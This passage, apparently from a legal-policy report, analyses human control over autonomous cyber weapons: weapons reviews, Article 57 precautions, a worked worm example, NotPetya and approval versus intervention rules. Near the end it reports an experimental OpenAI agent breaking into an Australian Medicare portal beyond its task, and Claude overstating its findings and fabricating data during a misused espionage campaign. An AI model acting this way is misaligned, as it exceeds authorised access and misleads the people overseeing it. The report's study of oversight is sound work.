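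The malware can destroy equipment, so the analysis treats it as a weapon. The main question is whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The malware appears to pass the first test because it looks for a controller that runs military equipment.

The second test is harder because State A does not fully control where the malware goes, and the malware will slow civilian computers on the way. Like the Tallinn experts, NATO CCDCOE does not consider a weapon unlawful for spreading this way if the slowdown is merely inconvenient. The weapon is unlawful if its spread would inevitably harm civilian networks enough to count as an attack on them. A working kill switch that let State A stop the spread at once would strengthen the case that the malware is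 lawful.

The review leaves much undecided. The scenario's checklist includes the probability that the malware will find the same controller in a civilian system, but the analysis never estimates it. The analysis also does not address whether a slowdown that only annoys office workers could injure someone in a hospital. Reviewers can confirm that a kill switch works in a laboratory, but they cannot know whether anyone will be watching when it is needed or whether every copy of the malware will receive the signal.

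The fuel-depot tool might well pass the same two tests. An operator could direct it at a military objective by releasing it inside a depot's closed network, and it need not reach any civilian controllers. Tattersall and Copeland are stricter. Where military and civilian systems use the same hardware that a tool attacks, they would require reviewers to confirm that the tool can tell the two apart. The fuel-depot tool cannot, so they would presumably refuse clearance or restrict it to networks whose owners the operator had identified. Under the more lenient approach, a tool could pass its review and still damage the water plant.

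### What a review cannot settle

A review judges a type of tool in its normal use, but a particular attack may differ in ways that matter. Boothby thought this problem especially serious for cyber weapons. During development a tool may be so generic that legal advice is speculation, because the harm depends on what the target computer is connected to and who relies on it. A commander may therefore not know in advance whether the weapon is lawful for the planned use. The lawyer advising on the attack then has to judge the weapon and the target together.

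Tattersall and Copeland are more optimistic because they expect most tools to serve a single task, and their optimism is probably justified for a tool like Stuxnet. Boothby's doubts apply to tools stored for later use. He would still review those during development and use the accompanying documents to record where commanders need further advice. That seems the best lawyers can do without a target.

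A review can also become outdated when the software changes. If programmers replace the flaw through which a tool enters a network, but its target and effect stay the same, Tattersall and Copeland think a state may not consider it a new weapon. If they change how it spreads, what it damages or what it targets, the tool needs further review. Software that modifies itself could make such a change without anyone deciding that it should, and states have not yet settled how much change requires a new review. Tattersall and Copeland expect reviews of adaptive tools to continue through training and use. But a tool that works alone in a closed network may never send back data, so reviewers may have only test results.

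Outsiders can check very little about legal reviews of cyber tools. According to Tattersall and Copeland, 14 states had publicly acknowledged conducting Article 36 reviews by 2021, and China, Russia, Japan and South Korea had told the UN experts on autonomous weapons that they did so too. Far fewer had said their reviews covered cyber capabilities. Britain said it reviewed them, Australia said it considered them reviewable, and the United States, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, had indicated that it would review them.

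A state can acknowledge that it conducts reviews without disclosing the results. No review of an AI-enabled cyber tool from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so it is not known whether any state tests such tools in the way Tattersall and Copeland recommend, or what conditions its lawyers attach.

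## Control at deployment against a particular target

Someone has to decide to release a tool into a real network, whatever conditions a reviewing lawyer has attached to it. That person may be the only one who has both the tool's test results and a current picture of the target. The designers finished too early to know the target, and the authority that approved the campaign may never have heard of the tool. Once the tool is out of reach, no one can change what it does, even if they learn something new about the target. On this view, humans control an attack if someone who understands both the tool and the target decides to use the tool against that target. Release is the last chance to make that decision, so we should assess control at that point.

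The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes a similar demand in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. One of its conditions for meaningful control is that a commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area "at the time of initiating a specific attack". ICRAC does not think this is enough, because it also rejects weapons that select their own targets.

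The position shows only that an operator has the opportunity to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Whether the operator does so depends on what the designers wrote down and what intelligence officers found out. The operator also has to accept how the finished tool recognises a target, and can decide only whether, where and when to use it.

### Three duties before release

Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I gives those who plan or decide upon an attack three duties. All three concern particular objects, and the decision to release a tool may be the first in a cyber operation that involves a particular object.

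The first requires them to do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military and have no special protection. Before a missile strike, this may mean checking one site. A self-copying tool acts on every machine it reaches that meets its condition, so the operator has to verify all the machines it might act on. In the worked example, an operator who checked every depot but never asked who else owned such controllers would have left any other owners' machines unverified.

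States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, so the operator need not trace every controller in the country. But the operator could ask who had bought that model, or first send out a copy of the tool that only reports the controllers it finds. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that states must map an adversary's network in advance where they can, even if this requires espionage. The operator could reasonably decide not to send the reporting copy because it might alert the enemy, but would then know less about where the tool could do damage and should confine the release more tightly.

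The second duty is to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental civilian harm. The operator could release the tool separately inside each depot's closed network, or use a tool that does not copy itself. If the designers had included a setting for permitted sites, the operator could fill it in. The operator depends heavily on earlier decisions here, because a safer tool is available on the day of the attack only if someone has already built it.

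The third duty is to refrain from launching an attack that would break the rule of proportionality. If the release counts as one attack, the operator has to weigh the expected damage at the water plant against the gain at the depots. The number of civilian controllers is a poor measure of the harm, because breaking two of them could mean an afternoon of low pressure or a town without drinking water for a month. An operator who never found out what the controllers did could not have made this comparison. Claiming that no harm was expected would be a weak defence if a feasible check would have revealed it.

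Jensen argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis, and that autonomous systems may one day do it as well as people or better. He quotes the ICRC's view that the design and use of AI systems in attacks must enable combatants to make these judgements themselves. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki replies that the law puts humans at the centre only because of its history, and that we should explore alternatives. This dispute makes almost no difference for a tool with a fixed condition. The tool in the worked example checks a model number and does no analysis of civilian harm, so a person has to do all of that analysis before release. The dispute matters for AI agents, whose operators might want to leave some of the analysis to the software.

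### When proportionality is judged

Margulies states the proportionality rule in terms of the harm "expected" and the advantage the planner "anticipates", so the rule compares two forecasts. We therefore have to judge the operator by what was foreseeable at release. The outcome does not change whether the release was lawful, even if a reckless release happens to miss every civilian controller or a careful one causes an unforeseeable accident.

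This strongly supports assessing control at deployment, but also shows a limit of that approach. A pilot's forecast usually has to hold for minutes, while a self-copying tool may act on its operator's forecast for weeks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) describes the general concern that autonomy increases the distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. The operator therefore has to predict further ahead, although the law still treats the decision as a single moment.

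Margulies thinks that the need for speed makes the timing of precautions more flexible in cyber operations than in conventional ones. A state may have to take some precautions long before an incident, such as gathering intelligence to train an autonomous agent, and can take others afterwards. He argues that in an armed conflict, providing a patch for affected civilian systems should reduce the harm counted against the attack. That may be reasonable for software faults, but a patch would not repair the damaged controllers at the water plant.

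Margulies's most striking example of early judgement concerns self-defence. A state under cyber attack may have no time to find out whether firewalls and milder responses would be enough before it uses force. He would let it rely on an advance "beta test" of those options, so that its software could respond at once to an all-out attack. This example belongs to the law on when a state may use force at all, so it is weak authority for judging the proportionality of a wartime attack months ahead. A state defending its power grid also has a practical reason to judge early, because it cannot choose when the other side strikes, whereas an operator who releases a worm against fuel depots normally chooses the day and can check the target again that morning.

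### Limits set beforehand

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon that they cannot guide or override after deployment, if they have limited it well enough beforehand. Wood therefore rejects the objection to judging control at release that a single decision, followed by weeks without supervision, is too little to count as control.

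Wood starts from weapons that armies already accept. Nobody steers an anti-tank mine or a fire-and-forget missile after releasing it, and some anti-missile systems have to fire without waiting for a person. None of these would qualify if meaningful control required direct control over every individual attack. People also don't fully control what any weapon does, since circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air. Wood concludes that human choices have to shape the use of force in ways that people can foresee and alter. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that control requires people in the policy loop.

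People can limit a weapon through its hardware, the place and time of its use, and the parameters by which it selects targets. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can reliably distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A commander can still use it responsibly by keeping it away from farms and building sites, or by releasing it at night when farmers are at home.

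The tool in the worked example has almost the same defect, since it cannot tell a depot from a water plant. The anti-tank commander can compensate by choosing an area with few bulldozers, but the tool's operator cannot, because the tool copies itself wherever it finds a connection. It has a targeting parameter, the controller's model, but no comparable limit on place. Wood says that responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time, so releasing such a tool into an open network would probably fall short of his standard.

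He would call that negligent control rather than a lack of control. In his view, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the weapon, though not over where the bullets land. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because a test that blind firing can pass does little to protect the people the bullets might hit. Elsewhere he sets a better standard, which requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results and to know how to narrow them. An operator who believed that the tool recognised depots would fail this standard, but one who knew that it recognised only a controller model, and had found out where that model was in use, would meet it.

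### Extending a person's will and handing it over

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will, by carrying out what the person has decided, from those to which people "offload" it, letting the machine's output replace their own decision. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets for a human to approve. People tend to defer to such recommendations, so a soldier might approve every strike without meaningfully controlling any of them. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

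An unsupervised weapon can be under better control than one that waits for a human to press a button, contrary to a common assumption. The unsupervised weapon's user must consider the targets, the bystanders and the limits before what Wood calls the moment of "no return", while a person approving a recommendation can do so without considering any of them.

Wood mentions cyber capabilities only in passing, so we have to extend his distinction to them. A worm with a fixed condition seems to be will-extending, since the condition stays as people wrote it and no recommendation replaces the operator's judgement. But this depends on what the operator thinks they are deciding. Releasing the tool in the worked example amounts to deciding to break every controller of one model that it reaches. The worm extends the operator's will if they accept that description and have considered which controllers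 those are, but if they meant to break only the controllers at depots, it carries out a decision they did not make.

An AI agent that receives only a goal is harder to classify. One of Wood's examples of a controlled machine is a thermostat, which also receives only a goal, so on his view an operator who gives a machine only a goal hasn't necessarily handed over the decision. He sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and leaves the rest to the thermostat. He can safely do so because it can only heat or cool the room, and he understands both. An agent told to stop fuel deliveries to an enemy base might have hundreds of ways to do it, including some its operator has never thought of and would forbid if asked.

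The range of actions open to the software therefore matters more than whether its instructions state a goal or a rule. If an operator names the network, limits the agent to closing valves at the depot and sets a time to stop, the agent may still be carrying out the operator's will even though it works out the order of steps itself. If the operator gives it the goal and open access to the enemy's networks, the agent chooses the target. The operator still set the goal, but Article 57 requires precautions about the objects attacked, which the operator did not choose.

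Wood also excludes systems that learn while in use. An agent that changes its plan on each new computer may not be learning in that sense, because the underlying model can stay the same. But the operator still has to foresee which computer the agent will damage, and an unchanged model does little to help with that.

### McFarland's test

Wood's argument allows people to do nothing after release. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), McFarland argues that people with legal duties during an attack must keep the practical ability to meet them, although the law does not specify how much they must be able to intervene. To do so, they need enough information about the attack, including how the weapon behaves and interacts with its targets and surroundings, and enough ability to affect the weapon's behaviour as changing circumstances require.

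The operator in the worked example could have met the information requirement before release by learning how the tool recognised a target and where matching controllers were. The second requirement is harder to meet, because the operator could do nothing once the tool was spreading. A strict reading of it would rule out every tool that nobody can recall, and control at deployment could never be enough.

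McFarland reads the requirement less strictly. He notes that states often tolerate missiles that cannot be guided in flight and mines that may lie unsupervised for a long time. He suggests treating the requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for and responds to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of breaking the law. Some risks are particular to autonomous weapons, such as software that fails in situations its developers did not plan for, or a failure that continues because nobody can intervene.

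The more that could go wrong after release, the more ability to intervene the operator needs. Little is needed for a tool that acts within an hour in a closed network, because circumstances have little time to change, but a great deal is needed for one that spreads for months through civilian networks. If the operator cannot have that much, they have to reduce the risk in another way or not use the tool. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack supports the same conclusion.

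This version is more useful than either extreme, but McFarland's summary gives no figure for acceptable risk and leaves the operator to estimate how quickly circumstances will change.

### How a judgement ages

A simple calculation shows why that estimate matters. Suppose an operator checks a site on the day of release and correctly concludes that it is a military fuel depot. Suppose also that on each later day there is a 1 per cent chance that this stops being true, perhaps because the army leaves or a relief agency takes over. If this invented rate stays constant, the probability that the site is still a military fuel depot after *t* days is 0.99^*t*. The table adds a second invented rate for comparison.

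| Days since the check | Still true at 1% a day | Still true at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

At the higher rate of 1 per cent a day, a judgement that was right at release is more likely wrong than right after 69 days. Over a short mission, this change hardly matters. The Israeli Harpy NG, a drone-like munition that Jensen cites, can circle for up to nine hours over an area that people have chosen before it strikes an enemy radar. At the same rate, the probability that an assumption still holds after nine hours would be above 0.99.

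A tool that acts at many sites relies on many assumptions at once. If a release depends on 12 sites remaining military, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of changing each day, the probability that all 12 are still military is 0.55 after five days and about 0.03 after 30. On average, about nine would still be military after 30 days. If the tool acted at every site then, most of the attack would go as intended, but some civilian damage would be almost certain.

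This calculation simplifies how assumptions go out of date. A site's location is unlikely to change, but its use may change overnight if the front moves. Sites are also not independent, because a ceasefire could make all 12 assumptions out of date on the same day. Still, the calculation suggests that before release an operator should write down the facts on which the attack depends, estimate how quickly each could change, and use those estimates to set a date after which the tool must not act. For at least a 95 per cent chance that an assumption still holds, the operator can allow about five days at the higher rate and 51 at the lower one. If the tool cannot reach its target within five days, the operator needs a faster route or some way to check the target again.

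The software can check some facts itself just before it acts, such as whether a controller still runs the same pumps. It usually cannot check who owns them now, so the expiry date matters most for facts about ownership and use.

Michael Carey proposes similar limits for drones in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that jamming and the pace of fighting in Ukraine have made human approval of every strike unworkable, so responsibility should attach to decisions that commanders can make carefully beforehand. A commander would classify each part of the battlefield by risk, decide how much autonomy to allow there and activate that permission for a limited time. When it expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode without needing a radio signal.

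Time limits suit cyber tools. Stuxnet, for example, had a date after which its copies were to stop spreading. Carey's map is harder to reproduce because it may be difficult to tell from a computer's network address which building it is in or who depends on it. His proposal also relies on a drone being able to estimate its own position, and a tool released into an unfamiliar network may have no comparable way to detect that it has left a depot and entered a waterworks.

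An expiry date would not necessarily have protected the water plant in the worked example either. If the plant was civilian all along, the belief that such controllers indicated a depot was already false on the day of release, and the tool could have done all its damage that day. An expiry date addresses information that goes out of date, which is a separate problem from failing to check it in the first place.

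### An agent whose operators chose no target

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The model selected the system to break into without anyone telling it to. The intrusion was not a cyber attack, because nobody could reasonably have expected it to cause injury or physical damage, and there was no armed conflict.

According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI assigned the task during internal training and evaluation, using research questions that a model was supposed to answer from published statistics. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

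According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found that anyone could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without logging in. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, according to an OpenAI statement reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

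OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were "not authorised to". Its account of the task supports this, since someone had asked for a statistic and, on the published evidence, nobody had chosen to break into the Medicare portal.

If deployment means releasing a particular tool against a particular target, there was no deployment against the portal. But people had decided to run a model with reduced safeguards, give it questions and let it reach live websites, and those decisions can still be examined. They determined which systems the agent could affect, and OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. When nobody chooses a target, the nearest equivalent of deployment is the decision to give the software a task and access to other people's computers.

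The person making that decision needs to know what the agent can reach and what it may do when the permitted route fails. That is difficult at OpenAI's scale. According to Information Age, its security team documented the breach in August after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Nobody could have considered each run's possible targets separately, so any human judgement had to be about the limits shared by many runs.

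According to OpenAI, the agent was also still looking for the statistic when it broke in. It was pursuing its operators' goal, but by means they had not authorised. An agent can therefore pursue the right goal without extending anyone's will in Wood's sense.

In an armed conflict, an operator who gave an agent a destructive goal but no target would struggle to meet the first duty in Article 57(2)(a), because there would be no identified objective to verify. The operator could instead verify everything the agent could damage, which might be possible inside a single military network. On networks that civilians also use, the operator would have to name the targets or keep the agent from acting until someone had checked the target it found.

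## Control at each propagation and payload step

The strictest view of human control would require a person to have control each time a tool spreads or does damage, even if the tool is a simple worm. People have similar control after release over an agent that has to wait until someone has checked its target. On the strict view, the decision to release a tool cannot cover everything that follows, because the operator knows too little when making it. In the worked example, nobody knew at release which 2,400 computers the tool would reach or which 14 controllers it would break.

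This view adapts a demand that Roff and Moyes made to UN delegates in April 2016, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They inferred from Article 57 that people must use their judgement "on an attack-by-attack basis". They placed this judgement at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone has to apply the law, so a strategic commander's orders are not enough. They would not allow an autonomous weapon to move from one attack to the next unless a human ordered it to.

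They accepted that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, so they did not ask for a decision before every shot. They left open how widely an attack may be spread and how long it may last. Their rule requires 14 orders if each of the 14 payload steps is a separate attack, but only one if the whole release is a single attack. They would probably distrust the single order, because they warned that the more broadly we define an attack, the less its commander knows about where force will be used. They gave widely scattered targets as an example. This concern applies to a worm whether we count its release as one attack or many.

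### Approving a step and being able to stop it

Control at each step can mean an approval rule, under which the tool waits at each step until a person approves, or an intervention rule, under which it continues unless a person stops it. If the person on duty falls asleep, the tool waits under an approval rule but keeps spreading and doing damage under an intervention rule.

Roff and Moyes propose a less strict rule than human approval of every step. A person must start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and afterwards a human, a process or another system should have some means of timely intervention. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A separate program that shut a worm down when it left a permitted network might therefore satisfy the intervention condition, even though no person would be acting at that moment.

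### Duties that continue after release

The Tallinn experts restated the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I as Rule 114 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition. According to the commentary quoted by Jensen, one of the experts, the duty continues throughout a cyber operation and requires situational awareness "at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage".

That duty is hard to reconcile with releasing a tool and forgetting about it. An operator whose worm never reports back may learn what it has done only from the news. But a person can be aware of an operation without approving each part of it. Having someone read regular reports on how far the tool had spread and what it had found would do much to meet the duty.

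Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack only once it becomes "apparent" that the attack would be unlawful, so an attacker who could not have seen this does not breach the duty. The duty of constant care partly closes this loophole by requiring attackers to stay aware, so they may not deliberately remain ignorant.

Jensen points out that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun, cannot be recalled once they have begun. The comparison with a worm is weak because a shell lands before anyone can learn much more about the target, whereas a worm may spread for weeks while new intelligence arrives. The word "suspend" also suggests an attack that is already under way.

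Jensen writes that all autonomous weapons, including cyber ones, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence they receive from outside or find themselves, so he does not use the comparison to excuse them. A tool in a closed network could meet this standard by recognising a civilian site and stopping, but the tool in the worked example could not do this.

Dustin Lewis addresses the period after release more directly in the volume edited by Liivoja and Väljataga. He argues that people acting for a state must set the limits the law requires both before and during the use of an autonomous cyber capability. If circumstances change materially after use begins, they arguably have to reconsider those limits. They may also need a way to monitor, suspend or cancel the operation, to the extent the applicable law requires. He hedges most of these claims, but reconsidering the limits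 would be difficult if the tool no longer accepted instructions.

These duties support the ability to intervene much better than they support approval, because none of them requires a person to approve each step in advance.

On a middle view, real-time human control is one of the feasible precautions under Article 57, and a state must exercise it when doing so would reduce the risk to civilians. On this view, most autonomous cyber attacks need some real-time control, because civilians and armed forces share so many networks and an earlier assessment may no longer be accurate. The amount of control needed depends on the software and its environment. A tool with fixed rules needs less than one that adapts, and a defensive tool that strikes back at an unforeseen intruder needs human control throughout.

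The exception applies only if commanders have validated a military target beforehand and the tool can easily identify it from technical data. The target must also be cut off from civilian systems, in surroundings that are unlikely to change, and the software must behave predictably and abort if there is doubt. Stuxnet comes close to meeting these conditions, at least inside the enrichment plant, but the fuel-depot tool does not.

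### Whether a human has to do the analysis

If Jensen is right that Article 57 requires an analysis but not a human analyst, no step needs a person's approval as such. He argues that the law should require the rules to be applied as well as possible, whoever or whatever applies them. He relies partly on Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself. States have not agreed on this. Greece and Germany told the UN weapons talks that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain said that direct human involvement in every detailed action of a system may be neither practical nor desirable.

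The best objection in Jensen's article comes from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist he quotes. Training a system to assess proportionality requires precisely labelled examples, but the legal terms may be deliberately vague so that commanders can use their judgement and defend it later. Jensen leaves open whether future technology can overcome this problem. He may be right that no rule forbids using a machine to attempt the assessment.

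Jensen's argument changes little in the worked example, because the tool did no such analysis. If no person did it before release, it had still not been done when the payload acted, and the attack fails both Jensen's test and the strict one.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, give a reason for human control that would hold even if machines followed the law better than people do. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. Shany and Shereshevsky cite George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War did not shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers, though the shot would have been lawful. An autonomous weapon that fires whenever the law allows removes the possibility of such restraint for both the attacker and the person under attack, and could lead militaries to use all the force the law permits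 instead of using force selectively.

They define meaningful human control as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, so their argument favours intervention rather than approval of every step. They concede that other considerations could outweigh the value of choice if autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, and that the argument would weaken if engineers could build machines that sometimes held back as people do.

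A worm that breaks every matching controller fits their description of force used to its full permitted extent. An operator who could still stop the attack might spare a lawful depot on learning that it also heated a town. But the operator would see only a line of text about a controller, whereas Orwell could see the man whose trousers were falling down. Their argument is about killing people, and it is much weaker when the target is a pump and the operator cannot see the people who depend on it.

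### What each rule would cost

If a reviewer needed one minute to approve each copy of the tool, the 2,400 copies in the worked example would take 40 hours. Approving only the 14 payload steps, at ten minutes each, would take 2 hours 20 minutes. These times are invented, but most other guesses would also leave a large gap, because there are about 171 copies for every payload step.

Forty reviewers could approve the copies in an hour if the requests arrived evenly, but many would probably arrive close together because copies make further copies. Almost all the requests would also be pointless, since at most 14 copies reached a computer with a controller to damage. A single reviewer would come across one of these roughly every three hours, and few people would still be paying attention when the two civilian controllers appeared among the 2,400 requests. Roff and Moyes started from the premise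 that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have human control in any substantive sense. Requiring approval for every copy would probably lead reviewers to approve requests in this way.

An intervention rule requires somebody to be ready to veto an action at any time, even though it seems like less work because nobody has to answer thousands of requests. The figures in the table are based on the tool staying active for 30 days.

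| Rule | Human work |
|---|---|
| Approve every copy, 1 minute each | 40 hours |
| Approve every payload step, 10 minutes each | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Approve every payload step after an hour's research | 14 hours |
| Keep one person on watch for 30 days | 720 hours |

A request for approval can wait until the reviewer is available, whereas a reviewer who can only object has to watch the tool continuously, because the pump may be destroyed before a late objection arrives. For a slow tool with few payload steps, approval therefore takes much less work than a continuous watch, though it may delay the attack.

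Both rules also need a connection. The enemy could notice each message and perhaps trace it, which could expose the whole operation. In a closed network, a tool that needed approval would never act, and an order to stop a tool could not reach it. Either rule would in effect have banned the use of Stuxnet inside the plant. Wood's reply that limits set beforehand can be enough is most convincing there.

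### Whether a check would have spared the water plant

A check before the payload would have helped only if the reviewer had information that the tool lacked. Suppose the tool had reported in each request that it had found a controller of the right model. All 14 requests would have been accurate, and a reviewer who believed that such controllers belonged to fuel depots would have approved them all. The operation would have taken over two hours longer and still damaged the water plant.

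The reviewer would have needed evidence of what each controller ran and for whom. Engineers often label the pumps, valves and sensors in a control system, and a label for chlorine dosing would suggest a waterworks. The name of the network or the other equipment on it might also have helped. If the labels were only numbers, the reviewer would have needed outside information, such as a map of the enemy's networks or a list of depots that intelligence officers had checked.

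To judge proportionality, the reviewer would have to identify the site and also find out who depended on the controller and how long a replacement would take. Ten minutes might be enough to recognise a waterworks, but hardly enough to estimate how many people would lose their drinking water. The programmers would also have had to make the tool collect this evidence, send it back and wait. They finished their work two years before anyone knew there would be a reviewer.

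Once the evidence is available, software can use some of it without a reviewer. In the worked example, a setting that listed permitted sites could have let the tool act on the 12 depot controllers, if it could reliably recognise them, and ask a person only about controllers not on the list. That might have reduced the number of requests from 14 to two. Two one-hour reviews would have taken less time than 14 ten-minute reviews.

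Under an intervention rule, the result depends on when the tool reports. If it reports only after acting, the operator learns about the water plant once the first controller is already broken, and can save at most the second. If it announces each payload step and waits ten minutes before acting, the operator can save both controllers, provided that somebody reads the message and recognises the plant.

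### NotPetya

It made sense to concentrate on the payload in the worked example because copying did no harm there, but NotPetya did harm as it spread. In June 2017 attackers released this malware through an update to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. It spread through company networks and made computers unusable, first in Ukraine and soon in other countries, where it disrupted shipping and the production of medicines. The White House blamed the Russian military in a February 2018 statement. Jensen cites that statement to support his remark that some cyber tools have been indiscriminate. Governments would disagree about whether NotPetya was an attack in the legal sense, because it scrambled data rather than breaking machinery.

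NotPetya did not look for a specific kind of target, such as a particular controller model. It was built to disable the computers it infected, so almost every propagation step was likely to cause harm, and its spread determined who was harmed.

A check on the first victim would have been worth little. The reviewer would have seen a Ukrainian business running Ukrainian accounting software, presumably the attackers' intended target, but could not have identified from that computer every foreign company the malware could reach through shared networks. The reviewer would have given approval with almost no information about the other victims.

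Checking every copy would have identified the foreign victims, but it would have required an enormous number of approvals. A more practical rule would have let the malware spread freely inside one organisation's network but required approval before it entered another's. A reviewer would then have had far fewer cases to consider, each involving a network with an identifiable owner.

The ability to intervene could also have limited the damage, because operators with a working stop signal could have used it when the first reports came from outside Ukraine. That would have been too late for some victims but not for all. There is no public evidence that NotPetya's operators had such a signal or would have used it, and human control protects civilians only if the people who have it want to protect them.

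### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

In September 2025 Anthropic detected intruders using its AI model Claude to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the intruders were a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Espionage is not an attack in the legal sense, and the duties in Article 57 apply only in armed conflict. But the campaign shows how often people stepped in when software did most of the work.

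Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People chose the targets. They later approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimates that people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per hacking campaign.

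The full report gives two examples of how the time was divided.

| Task | AI working alone | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a way into a network | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting information from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Even if we pair the longest review with the shortest period of AI work, human review makes up only one-seventh of the combined time in each example. Approving every action would have been impractical because, at its peak, the AI often made several requests per second. At two requests per second, it would make 7,200 requests in an hour, and approving them at one minute each would take 120 hours.

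Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. Any planning or checking that people did elsewhere would be missing from its data, so people may have done a larger share of the work than it estimates.

The share of work done by software is a poor measure of human control. The intruders gave the AI much harder tasks than any worm performs, but they still made several decisions while the operation was running. The tool in the worked example has one simple condition and runs without any human decision after release. If we looked only at how advanced the software was, we would probably worry more about the AI operation, even though people made more decisions while it was running.

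Where the human decisions come also matters. The intruders reviewed the operation when it was about to become more serious, not at each scan or login. This resembles approving payload steps and letting most propagation steps run without approval.

However, the reviewers depended on what the AI told them. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including passwords that did not work, so the group had to validate its results carefully. A false report in an espionage campaign may only waste time, but in an attack on fuel depots, an agent that wrongly described a waterworks as a depot could lead a reviewer to approve damaging it. Reviewers therefore need to see some of the original evidence, such as the labels on the pumps, as well as the agent's summary.

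### Agents that plan their own steps

Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that human supervision becomes a formality when a system acts faster than a person can review its actions. If an action finishes before anyone can intervene, commanders are responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made. Oktenli expects the problem to grow, and cites a joint warning by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that advanced AI models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

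Oktenli also points out that under step-by-step approval, an agent can do serious harm through a series of actions that each look permissible, and faster reviewers would not fix this. Suppose an agent has to stop fuel deliveries to an enemy base. It reads a diagram of the pipes, changes the threshold on a pressure alarm, opens one valve and closes another. A reviewer might reasonably approve each action, but together they might burst a pipe beside a housing estate. Programmers can study a fixed worm's whole sequence of actions before release, but if an agent chooses each action from what it has just found, there may be no complete sequence to study until the operation is nearly over.

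Oktenli proposes requiring approval for fewer actions and making those approvals binding. A mechanism outside the AI model would check whether the system had permission to act. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if it did not receive authorisation within that time. It could collect information without approval, but a person would have to authorise any action that would cause irreversible harm.

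This rule requires approval only for grave actions, which fits the consequences in the worked example. The tool could make its 2,400 copies freely but would need approval 14 times. If nobody answered, the depots and the water plant would both survive. For malware like NotPetya, spreading itself would have to count as a grave action.

The article describes a design but reports no trials of it. Somebody would still have to decide in advance which actions are grave. Closing a heating-fuel valve for a few hours in January may burst a town's pipes, even though the action looks reversible. The length of the pause is also difficult to set. If the system waits ten minutes and a proper check of the site takes an hour, careful reviewers will let every request expire. Their commander may then lengthen the pause, find more reviewers or tell them to check less thoroughly.

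## Assessing the whole chain of decisions

A reviewer who checks a payload step relies on evidence that the programmers designed the tool to collect. Because people at one stage depend heavily on work done at others, some governments and writers would assess the whole chain of decisions, from the policy behind a weapon to the review of what it did, rather than a single decision point.

Britain argued for assessing the whole chain of decisions in *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a working paper for the 2018 UN weapons talks. It described control as the cumulative effect of safeguards across a weapon's life cycle, such as design standards, testing, training and orders, so no single safeguard has to be sufficient. A missile that nobody can recall may still be under control if engineers tested it thoroughly and a commander aimed it at an isolated target.

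Assessing the whole chain of decisions suits cyber operations, in which no single person may know enough to control the attack. But it provides no way to judge when the safeguards are together sufficient.

### Developers, commanders and operators

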